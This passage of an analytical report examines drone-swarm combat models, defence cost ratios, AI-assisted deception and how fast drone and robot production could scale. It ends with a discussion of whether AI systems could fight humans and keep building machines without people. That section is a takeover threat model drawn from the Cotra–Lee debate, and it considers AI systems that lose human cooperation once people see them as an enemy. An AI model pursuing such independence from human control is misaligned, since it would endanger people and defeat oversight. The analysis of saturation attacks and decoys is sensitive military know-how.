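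The formula can also compare two purchases. Clark and colleagues describe a planner who faces 50 attackers and can buy defenders that fire twice as fast as the attackers but have only two-thirds of their range, or defenders that match the attackers in both. The formula gives a requirement of about 99 of the faster-firing drones or 83 of the longer-ranged ones, so the longer-ranged drone is the better buy if it costs no more than about 20% extra.

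The defence collapses when its weapons' range falls below a certain point. The effective size of the attacking swarm then rises 10 to 100 times, so 50 attackers would count as 500 to 5,000. Elsewhere the same paper puts the rise at 100 to 1,000 times. This is probably because the attackers keep a certain distance from the defenders, and defenders whose weapons don't reach that far rarely get a useful shot. Making up for the missing range by adding more of these defenders is extremely expensive.

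The critical range comes from this model, not from measurements of a real weapon. Clark and colleagues kept the attackers' avoidance distance fixed, so they didn't test how changing it would affect the critical range. But the mechanism is plausible in practice, because a short-range gun beside a power station can't stop a drone that stays out of its range on the way to another target.

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an estimate can depend on how a model treats losses. The paper, which shares two authors with the first, calculates how many defenders it takes to protect a target from 50 attackers. It uses three models, and in each one a computer plans the defenders' flight paths.

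| Model | Defenders needed if attackers have 10% more range | Defenders needed if defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed defenders still scare off attackers | 21 | 21 |
| A defender's influence fades as its chance of survival falls | 52 | 37 |
| A defender's influence ends when its chance of survival falls to 50% | 65 | 30 |

Walton and colleagues reject the figure of 21. In that model, attackers keep avoiding defenders that are almost certainly dead, so the computer learns to herd attackers with wrecks, an error they call "ghost herding". They also compared all three models with 200 random simulations of a much larger battle between 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders. The second and third models came close to the simulation results, while the first greatly overstated the target's chance of survival.

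When the attackers have a 10% advantage in range, the two credible estimates of the number of defenders needed still differ by a quarter, at 52 and 65. If the defenders have that advantage instead, the first estimate falls to 37 and the second to 30. An army using such a calculation to decide how many defenders to buy would need to know the enemy's weapon range to within a few per cent, but in Ukraine both sides' equipment changes every few months.

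### Defences that stop a share and defences that run out

Defence against drones begins with finding them. The Hoover Institution's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a chapter from an American think tank, lists four methods: radar, receivers that pick up radio signals, microphones and cameras. Defenders can then jam the drone, take over its controls, shoot at it with guns or small missiles, or send up an interceptor drone. Jamming was the most common response in early 2025. The chapter adds that attacking the control station or data hub often works best, since it can stop many drones at once.

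Nets are a simpler defence, and both armies in Ukraine hang them over roads and positions to catch small drones. Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves. Each shot costs little more than the electricity, but the equipment is expensive and has a short range. A laser has to stay on one drone at a time, and fog or smoke weakens it. Microwaves can affect several drones at once, so they may work best against a tight group.

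For the contest between numbers and quality, what matters most is how a defence behaves as more drones arrive. Jamming and nets stop a share of them, however many there are. Missiles, guns and interceptors can stop a certain number before the crews run out of ammunition or time. Here are two invented defences, each of which lets 10 drones out of 50 through:

| Drones in one wave | Get through if the defence stops 80% | Get through if the defence stops up to 40 |
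|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 200 | 40 | 160 |

Against a defence that can stop 40 drones before reloading, an attacker who sends 200 drones instead of 50 gets 160 through instead of 10, which is 16 times as many for four times the drones. This is the strongest case for using large numbers of cheap drones, but it depends on the drones arriving together. If the 200 came in four equal waves and the defenders had time to reload between them, only 10 from each wave would get through, or 40 in total.

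The two kinds of defence work much better together. Against a wave of 200 drones, jamming that stops 80% would let 40 through, and guns that can stop 40 would let 160 through. Together they would stop all 200, because the guns would face only the 40 that got past the jamming. Cody argues that an army can overcome a 90% loss rate by launching 10,000 drones. That works against jamming alone, but is less convincing if the 1,000 that survive then face another defence.

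The share of drones a defence stops also changes over time. Jamming stopped fewer once fibre-optic drones and terminal guidance arrived. Defences can also improve, and the Hoover Institution reports that many American drones sent to Ukraine became largely ineffective after a few weeks of combat because Russia adapted so fast. It expects swarms to remain easier to counter than single drones, presumably because failed links do more harm to a swarm that relies on shared data.

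In Clark and colleagues' simulation of a search by underwater vehicles, the survivors took over the areas of lost vehicles when they could share data. In an example where they couldn't, losses cut the area covered from 100% to 66%. By cutting the links between drones, a jammer can keep a swarm from making up for its losses in this way, without destroying any drones itself.

### What each side pays

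A defence that works can still lose the exchange if it costs too much. CSIS prices a Shahed at about $35,000. A Patriot PAC-3 missile costs the US Army about $4 million, so a defender who fires one at each Shahed spends roughly $114 for every dollar the attacker spends.

No country could pay that at the scale of the war in Ukraine. At one Patriot missile per drone, stopping 90% of the roughly 55,000 one-way attack drones Russia launched in 2025 would have cost $198 billion, about three times Ukraine's total war spending at its September 2025 rate. Patriots are also among Ukraine's few weapons that can stop ballistic missiles, so firing one at a drone leaves the country less protected against them.

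Interceptor drones reverse the cost ratio. If one costs $3,000 (an assumed round number, not a quoted price) and half of them hit, each interception costs $6,000, or 17 cents for every dollar the attacker spends. Stopping the same 90% would cost about $300 million a year, plus the cost of radars and crews. The crews would also take time to train.

Using the same interceptor against a $500 FPV drone would cost the defender $6,000 a kill, or $12 for each dollar the attacker spends. That may still be worthwhile to save a tank or a life, but an army can't do it thousands of times a day. Near the front, nets and jammers make more sense because their cost doesn't rise with each drone they stop.

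The Hoover Institution notes that American forces in the Middle East faced the same imbalance, using interceptors far more expensive than the drones launched by Iran's allies, and calls this unsustainable as drones get cheaper and better. The same cost comparison applies to Iran's own drone attacks in 2026, since Iran designed the Shahed. Defenders who fired a Patriot at a Shahed spent about 114 times what the drone cost, while those with a cheap gun or interceptor in the right place probably spent less than the attacker.

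Exchange ratios compare what the weapons cost and leave out the damage done by those that get through. Suppose Russia launches 100 Shaheds for $3.5 million, and cheap interceptors stop 90 of them for $540,000. The other ten hit something. If each hit causes more than about $300,000 of damage, the attack costs the defender more than it cost Russia. A large transformer can cost several million dollars, so a country can spend far less on interceptors than the attacker spends on drones every night and still lose its electricity.

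The damage a drone would do can also justify an expensive missile. If a Shahed has an even chance of destroying a $20 million transformer, a $4 million Patriot that shoots it down prevents $10 million of expected damage. The defender is in trouble when the enemy sends more drones than the defender has missiles, or adds decoys that look the same on radar.

### How AI could help the side that hides

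Large numbers of machines are useful only if they can find something to hit. Burdette and his colleagues at RAND recommend that the US military use AI to support deception as well as mass. They disagree with the many military planners who have hoped that AI would make hiding nearly impossible by combining satellite pictures, radio signals and radar faster than any analyst could.

ScienceBlog reports on the idea of "fog of war machines", software that would manage all of an army's deception. It would direct physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. It might also reveal some real units to add to the confusion. Deception in past wars, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on a few talented amateurs. AI might let an army deceive its enemy systematically and all the time.

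The argument is partly mathematical. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Someone trying to hide could try to create the hard cases. The researchers add that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have.

The mathematics proves less than it seems to, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers to the worst cases. Delivery companies find good routes every day, even though route planning is also NP-hard. Similarly, a commander needs a picture just good enough to choose where to send the next drone. The point about missing information is stronger, because no amount of computing can reveal what is in a cellar that no sensor has covered.

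*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) had already argued that technologies of misdirection were winning, and Edward Geist later co-wrote the RAND report. The full version in War on the Rocks describes deception meant to leave the enemy with data that makes no sense to people or machines. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples to learn from, so an army might also put false traces into its real signals.

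Cheap drones weaken the case for decoys. If 10 real guns stand among 40 convincing decoys, an attacker who can't tell them apart needs an average of five hits for each gun it destroys. A hit with a Shahed costs $350,000, so almost any decoy is worth its price. But a hit costs only $1,840 for a crew whose FPV drones have terminal guidance, and a decoy has to cost less than that for the defender to lose less money than the attacker. An observation drone can also fly closer for a second look, which a satellite can't do.

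Hiding still works for the soldiers in Ukraine's dugouts. Lanchester's square law doesn't apply to them, because a thousand drones overhead can't all attack a target that only one of them has seen. In 1962 the American analyst Seymour Deitchman modelled guerrilla ambushes by combining equations for aimed and blind fire, since the hidden side can see its targets and the side in the open can't. His model helps explain how a small hidden force can hold off a much larger one.

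A soldier who hides in a cellar all day can't do much else, while the 28 robots near Lyman could advance but not hide.

### When cheap mass wins

Cheap machines have their best chance against an enemy that relies on a few expensive defences and has many targets it can't move or bury, such as power stations, airfields and columns of vehicles. The attacker can choose when to strike and send more machines at once than the defences can handle. Even a ninefold advantage in quality won't save the defender in that case, because the better weapons run out.

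Large numbers of drones help less against infantry spread over a wide area. Extra drones have nothing to shoot at until one of them finds a dugout, and then a handful is enough. An attacker can still wear the infantry down over months, as both armies in Ukraine are trying to do, but the attacker's losses and results rise roughly in proportion to the number of drones it sends. This is closer to the linear law, where quality is worth as much as quantity. It helps explain why better guidance has helped Ukraine's drone crews so much.

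The engineer Austin Vernon argues in his blog post *Imagining the Drone Air Force* that cheap attack drones become far less useful once the enemy learns to stop them with guns on trucks and helicopters, interceptor drones or jamming. He allows that they can still be worth using if they briefly overwhelm the defences or the targets are valuable enough. The exchange ratios support his argument for drones the size of a Shahed, but much less so for FPV drones, which are so cheap that only a defence with almost no cost per shot can match them on cost.

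A cheap defence still has to be in the right place, which is hardest for large countries. An attacker can send 200 drones at one city, while the defender has to protect dozens without being sure which will be attacked next. If every city needs enough interceptors for the largest possible raid, the defender may have to buy many times as many interceptors as the attacker buys drones. At $3,000 per interceptor and $35,000 per Shahed, the defender can buy almost 12 interceptors for each drone before it spends more than the attacker on the weapons alone.

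## How fast drones and robots could be built

A raid of 200 drones is much more dangerous if the attacker can send another 200 the next night, which depends on how many drones its factories make and how quickly they could make more. The most detailed public estimate is in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI. At the wartime growth rates it covers, the world's drone output could rise tenfold in roughly three to four and a half years. Output of four-legged robots could grow faster, but it starts from a far lower level and would soon be limited by a shortage of precision gearboxes. Production of large walking guns would have to start from nothing.

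### What the world makes now

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work within a few years, so that demand for them is almost unlimited. They look at how fast robot output is growing today and how much past wars sped up production of other goods, then work out which factories and parts would run short. They assume throughout that ordinary engineers, managers and workers build the robots.

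| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

The number for humanoids is the least reliable guide to future production. Most buyers today want them for research or marketing, since few can do useful work. Output is also still low, which makes it easy to double. The American company Figure says it went from making one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days, a 24-fold rise that nobody could repeat many times.

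Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because companies buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

If the trends continued, there would be about 312 million drones by 2031. This seems to be a running total rather than one year's production, because annual output would reach only about 73 million if it doubled every 33 months.

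### What past wars did to output

The study compares annual production growth before and after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2.8 means that each year factories made 2.8 times as many units as the year before. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
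| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

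Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. That would shorten the doubling time to 10–16 months for established products such as drones, and to 5–8 months for quadrupeds. American output of aircraft and tanks fell sharply as soon as demand ended.

The range leaves out the largest speed-up, for rubber, and the smallest, for drones. Rubber is a special case because the industry started near zero and took four years to build. The drone figure of 1.32 times a year probably includes civilian drones, because it is close to the growth of all drones, 1.29 times a year at a 33-month doubling time. Production of FPV drones grew far faster, from the output of a few workshops to more than 2 million a year.

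If so, the present trend already includes demand from one large war, so applying the full wartime speed-up to it may count some of that demand twice.

A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings. For drones, that gives:

- at the present 33 months per doubling, 110 months, or just over nine years
- at 16 months, 53 months
- at 10 months, 33 months.

If another shock sped up drone production by only the factor of 1.2 in the table, output would double about every 19 months and take more than five years to rise tenfold.

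A doubling time of 10 to 16 months is close to the one year that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, which would have to double everything at once. Drone makers could grow that fast with human workers because drones are a tiny part of industry. They can take workers, chips and batteries from other businesses, at least until drones use a large share of what those businesses have.

### Factories come first

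Even with unlimited money, building a new robot factory takes months or years. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is the fastest possible in China, where 10 to 12 is usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. If two rivals then doubled their output every year, the one whose factories opened 15 to 18 months earlier would keep producing 2.4 to 2.8 times as much as the other.

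Western countries could avoid most of this delay by converting car factories, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford refitted a very large plant in Louisville for electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. But Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus, points out in a guest commentary for RUSI, *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, that car makers set up their plants to build the same model for years, while drone makers in Ukraine change their designs within weeks. A converted plant could turn out huge numbers of a drone that no longer gets past the enemy's jammers.

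Liangping, a district of Chongqing in China, wants to use the city's car and motorcycle suppliers to make drones faster and more cheaply, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026). The report gives no production figures.

Factory space could be a bigger obstacle for legged robots than the study implies. The study estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 workers and about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This assumes that factories make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, a figure based on 60% of the output the American company Agility hopes to reach at its RoboFab plant. RoboFab now makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so it would have to make 12 to 40 times as many in the same space to match that rate.

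Drones hardly have this problem. ThePrint describes how Russian producers went from assembling hundreds in basements and garages to making tens of thousands under state contracts. Drone production is also cheap to set up and easier to staff when workers are scarce.

### Then the gearboxes run short

An electric motor spins fast but with little force. A reducer, the precision gearbox between the motor and the joint, trades that speed for the force a robot needs to lift its leg. High-precision planetary reducers suit joints that bear a lot of weight, and by Denain and Rivière's count, the world makes about 3 million of them a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each, or 750,000 quadrupeds at four each.

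These ceilings are generous because they assume that nobody else gets any reducers. They also can't be added together, since the same reducer can't go into both a humanoid and a quadruped. Even so, quadruped makers would reach 750,000 a year, about nine times their 2025 output, in early 2028 if they kept growing at the present rate.

The ceiling will probably have risen by then. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, but unlike chips they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are investing heavily in making them. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they think a sudden surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Other parts would then run short. At today's supply, torque sensors and high-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position) would each limit production to 2.5 million quadrupeds a year, and servo motors would limit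 it to 10 million. Denain and Rivière warn that public figures for these parts are scarce and probably too low.

Robots with good hands would need many more small reducers. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the motors and gears that move its joints. A four-legged robot that only carries a gun doesn't need hands, but a robot that reloads the gun or changes its own battery probably does.

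Drones don't need reducers or joints. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. A hundred million drones, each with one camera and a 0.15 kilowatt-hour battery (an assumed size), would use less than 2% of those cameras and less than 1% of that battery capacity. Denain and Rivière think propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually run short, but manufacturers can expand propeller production far more easily than reducer production.

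### Where this could lead by the end of 2030

The study puts these limits together by supposing that demand jumps at the end of 2027. Its estimates are yearly rates of production at the end of 2030:

| Type | Achievable | Plausible if most things go well | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
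| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | more than 15 million |

The study's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8–15 million. Production of legged robots grows rapidly for only about two years in this scenario, because manufacturers spend much of 2028 building plants and waiting for parts. Drone makers could start expanding almost at once.

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build other robots, and don't model AI systems that manage the expansion better than people could. They expect robot labour to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production. Their ranges are therefore probably too low in the later years for a war supplied by self-copying factories. But the ranges may also be too high for any war, because Denain and Rivière assume that nobody bombs the factories and that parts move freely between countries.

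### What Ukraine and Russia are making

Figures from the war suggest that small drones can multiply even faster than in the study, at least for a few years, though officials often mix up capacity, plans and output. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, January 2026) put the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, across more than 160 companies. In July, Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and planned to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026).

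Urbanski estimates that Ukraine made around 4 million drones and other robots in 2025. If Ukraine makes 8 to 10 million in 2026, production is doubling every 9 to 12 months.

The even faster growth in the headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, was in the ministry's purchases, not in production. Its procurement agency's deliveries of FPV drones rose to nearly 3.7 times the earlier level, an increase of about 270%, and its FPV contracts for 2026 already exceeded those for all of 2025 by 54%, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). Deliveries can grow faster than production when the state finds the money to use idle factories.

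Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said Russian companies could supply more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, as many as they had made in a month in 2023, TASS reports. That would be about 5.5 million a year. If the roughly thirtyfold rise took three years, output doubled about every seven months. *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, citing intelligence, says Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. Ukrainian intelligence about a Russian plan is weak evidence, but the figure is in the same range as Manturov's.

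Ukraine's 10 million and Manturov's 5.5 million add up to nearly the 16 million drones that Denain and Rivière count for the whole world in 2025. Either the claims are inflated or the study's 33-month doubling time is already too long, and probably both are partly true.

Production of larger drones has not grown in the same way. In January, Syrskyi said Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to use up to 1,000 a day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia plans to use up to 1,000 attack drones against Ukraine* (2026). Shpodareva reports that by August, Ukrainian military intelligence counted about 2,800 a month with piston engines and 3,000 with jet engines, or about 190 a day in total. The two counts may not cover the same models. But a deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia cut production in July while it switched its factories to the jet versions,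 so adapting to the enemy's defences can reduce a side's output.

Materials limit the growth of these drones too. A carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan could raise Russia's annual drone production by 28,000, or 78%, by 2029, according to leaked Russian documents described in *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026). If that growth takes three years, production would double in about three and a half. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to make 1,000, according to *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026).

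Factories build crewed aircraft even more slowly. Since the start of the war, Russia's armed forces have received 64 Su-34 and Su-35 fighters, according to a RUSI analyst cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia's aircraft output more than doubles as drone production surges* (2026).

An army also needs people to launch the drones its factories make. If each crew launches 20 drones a month, using 8 million a year would take about 33,000 crews, or 200,000 people at six to a crew. If each crew launches 100 a month, it would take 40,000 people.

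### Why the United States makes so few

The United States struggles to buy drones in the tens of thousands, despite having plenty of money and a large aircraft industry. After a competition that ended in March 2026, the Pentagon ordered 22,320 FPV drones, all due within four and a half months. By 25 August, companies had delivered 13,440, and only three of the 11 suppliers had finished (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Ukraine could make that many in about 15 hours at its official capacity.

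Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using Chinese components, and other countries make too few motors, batteries, chips and sensors. The Pentagon knew this and meant the orders to encourage companies to make more. There are signs that this is working. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from a second competition, which officials say are cheaper and rely more on American suppliers. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 by 2027, about as many as Ukraine makes in a week if Zelensky's figure is right.

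Money doesn't seem to be the main problem. The Pentagon says it invested more than $6 billion in uncrewed systems in a year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. In September, US Army units had 10,000 small attack drones, and the Army was distributing 30,000 more. The colonel in charge said the remaining work was training everyone to fly them, MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* reports.

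### China's hold on the parts

China publishes no figure for military drone production that can be compared with Ukraine's or Russia's, but its civilian drone industry is the largest in the world. Choi's *민간 드론 세계 80%* ("80% of the world's civil drones", 2026) reports that China exported 4.9 million drones in 2025, and cites a RUSI estimate that Chinese companies supply about 80% of the world's small and medium civil drones and their parts. Yam News' *大陸無人機稱霸全球市場* (2026) reports from Chinese customs data that exports in the first half of 2026 were about 25% higher than a year earlier. At that rate exports double about every three years, much more slowly than output in Ukraine, though a war would give Chinese manufacturers a reason to speed up.

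Urbanski repeats a popular estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year on command. This is hard to believe, because it is about 60 times the world's production in 2025, and Denain and Rivière think the whole world would struggle to reach a billion a year by the end of 2030.

Urbanski's case about robots and their parts is stronger. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. Chinese firms took almost 90% of the humanoid market in 2025. Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000, while American makers together sold fewer than 500. The parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as those for a Chinese one. Urbanski doesn't expect humanoids to do the fighting, but he argues that armed quadrupeds, aircraft and boats may use the same actuators, batteries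 and sensors.

China also makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors and robot actuators, and it has been tightening export controls on rare earths since 2025. When magnet shipments stalled, German car suppliers nearly had to stop their production lines, and production of Tesla's Optimus robot stopped.

The reducer ceilings are based on the world's total supply, but a country at war with China could not draw on all of it. No matter how many drone factories it had, it would have to share the few magnets made outside China until new plants opened.

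The same dependence weakens the claim that whichever side replaces its losses faster will win. Ukraine says it now makes drone components at home, but Roblin writes that both Ukraine and Russia build their millions of drones from cheap Chinese parts. If China stopped selling motors to one of them, that could change which side builds drones faster, without any fighting.

### Why a walking gun would multiply slowly

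Production of small drones can expand quickly because industries already make their parts by the million. Walking artillery would need joints much stronger than those in any robot now sold in large numbers. If a 15-tonne machine puts half its weight on one foot, a metre to the side of the hip, the hip has to resist about 74,000 newton-metres, roughly 200 times what a strong humanoid's knee can manage. Figure says in *BotQ* that its suppliers could scale to 3 million actuators within four years, but those are for human-sized robots and would be far too weak for walking artillery.

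Hydraulic cylinders could move the legs, as they do in the six-legged firefighting robot. They are not especially scarce, because construction companies buy hundreds of thousands of excavators a year, each with at least four large cylinders. A walker with six legs and three joints per leg would need 18, so a thousand walkers would need about as many as 4,500 excavators. Manufacturers would probably have more trouble with the fast, precise valves that control the legs, and with assembling a machine that nobody has built in quantity.

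Few plants can make barrels for 155 mm howitzers. A plant has to forge a long piece of high-strength steel, heat-treat it, bore it and cut the rifling, with large machines that do little else. The US Army depends heavily on one arsenal, at Watervliet in New York. Barrels also wear out, often after a couple of thousand shots. A howitzer that fired 50 shells a day would need a new one about every 40 days, or nine a year, and walking guns would draw on the same supply as the guns already at the front. Walkers that launched rockets would not need these barrels, though factories would still have to build their legs.

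There seem to be no public figures for how fast the world could increase its output of artillery barrels. The closest evidence is tank production in the Second World War, since each tank needed a gun. American tank production grew more than fourfold a year, and Soviet production nearly doubled each year while parts of the country were under occupation. Output of heavy weapons can therefore grow quickly once a state turns its whole industry over to them. However, most of those tank guns were much smaller than a modern howitzer, and both countries already had tank designs and factories to expand.

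Synthetic rubber may be a better precedent for walking artillery, because that industry also had to start from almost nothing. Building it took four years, and in that time a drone industry that doubled every 10 to 16 months would grow 8- to 28-fold.

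## Whether machines could keep fighting and building without people

People run all the factories that make drones and robots today, along with the mines and power stations that supply them. AI systems fighting people could outbuild their enemy only if other people worked for them, willingly or under force, or if machines took over the work.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after everyone on Earth suddenly died, using the chips, power plants and robots it already had. Cotra, who works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

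The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed with her on Twitter, and the magazine Asterisk brought them together for a longer debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never arrives.

### What the machines would have to do

To keep running, the AI systems would have to repair their power supply, their buildings and the robots that do the repairs. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Eventually they would need more chips, and the work would include, according to Cotra, mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers, and building new data centres and power plants.

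The robots needed for this work would also have to be in place before people died. If people were still building and maintaining the power plants when they died, AI systems capable of the work might not be able to build the robots in time. Cotra expects only a short gap between AI being able to do the work and robots being in place to do it, because AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate. She doubts that regulation or habit would hold them back for more than a couple of years.

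In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she divides automation into stages. Today, removing all the people from any major sector would stop all its output, because machines such as combine harvesters still need people. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce something, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when people only get in the way, as they now do in chess.

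An industry that could only just run without people might still lose a production race badly, so the factory argument requires more than self-sufficiency. Binder's estimate that an automated economy would double about once a year assumes much more advanced AI, able to do human work at a competitive cost.

Cotra expects AI research to go through these stages first, starting within the next couple of years and finishing about three years later. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including how to control robots, from far less data than today's systems need. Much of her confidence about physical work depends on this.

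Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first fully capable humanoid robot prototype and a fleet of 100 million to a billion. He bases this on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, at a university in Virginia, he saw a Starship delivery robot, a box on wheels that carried lunches at four miles an hour. It worked well, and he wrote that robots like it would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but such robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis also work now, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get them approved.

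Lee's examples are good evidence about what happens if Cotra is wrong about research, but they don't show what would happen if she is right, because neither company had AI systems that could do its engineers' work.

### Hands and touch

Lee and Cotra disagree about why today's humanoid robots are so little use. Lee thinks their bodies are a large part of the problem. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes precise force, and a human hand is full of touch sensors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a hand feels, which would leave AI systems with nothing to learn from.

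Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, gave the usual reply that a robot hand might make up for a poor sense of touch with infrared or other sensors, much as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for seeing less well than people do. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. If so, better software could make existing robots much more useful without changing their hands.

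Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks, though people might first have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. That would be a big job, but factories already arrange their equipment to suit robots. Clumsy hands would be a more serious problem in repair work, where a robot has to deal with whatever has broken.

### Robots that wear out

Lee's stronger objection is that robots wear out quickly. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, such as a cut finger, by itself. He compares robots to aeroplanes, which outdo birds in many ways, although nobody can build a machine that both flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

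Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate to the number of robots that self-sufficiency requires if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that growth in manufacturing is predictable once it has started. But a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying, and he thinks nobody can predict how long it will take to make a reliable one. He said Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but the remaining improvement was very hard to forecast.

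The two questions can be put together in a rough calculation. Epoch AI's researchers count about 16,000 humanoids built in 2025. Suppose output doubles every year, which is slower than its recent growth, and that self-sufficiency takes 20 million working robots:

- If no robot wears out, the fleet reaches 20 million in 2035.
- If each robot lasts a year, the fleet reaches 20 million in 2036.
- If each robot lasts a week, it takes until about 2041, and factories have to build a billion robots a year.

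If production kept doubling steadily, it would make up for poor durability surprisingly quickly, and the first two dates are close to Cotra's. But that growth depends on customers paying for the robots, and few would buy a second one if the first broke within a week, so the doubling would stop long before 2041.

Cotra also replies that very intelligent AI systems might do without humanoids by directing people and robots in laboratory research and developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. The idea resembles the nanotechnology stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe, and is just as speculative.

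### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this has never been written down.

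Cotra says that companies will train AI systems on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that the systems may also become good enough at learning to work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that automation would bring such large gains. Chip plants have probably automated most of their routine work already, so replacing the remaining people might save some salaries without making the plants much faster. Collier and Cotra argued that automation could help build more plants. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and other countries that try to build plants run short of trained people. Software that had the Taiwanese workers' knowledge could run a new plant anywhere. Lee agreed that this would be profitable, but thought that if the knowledge is hard to pass on to an American engineer, it may be hard to pass on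 to an AI system too.

Companies probably have enough incentive to try recording what experienced workers know, but in a war the timing would matter. Recording it takes years of the workers' cooperation, which AI systems could get in peacetime but would mostly lose once people recognised them as an enemy. The systems could still learn by trial and error, but that is slow and expensive in a chip plant, and people might be attacking the plant in the meantime.

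### Mines, poles and crawl spaces

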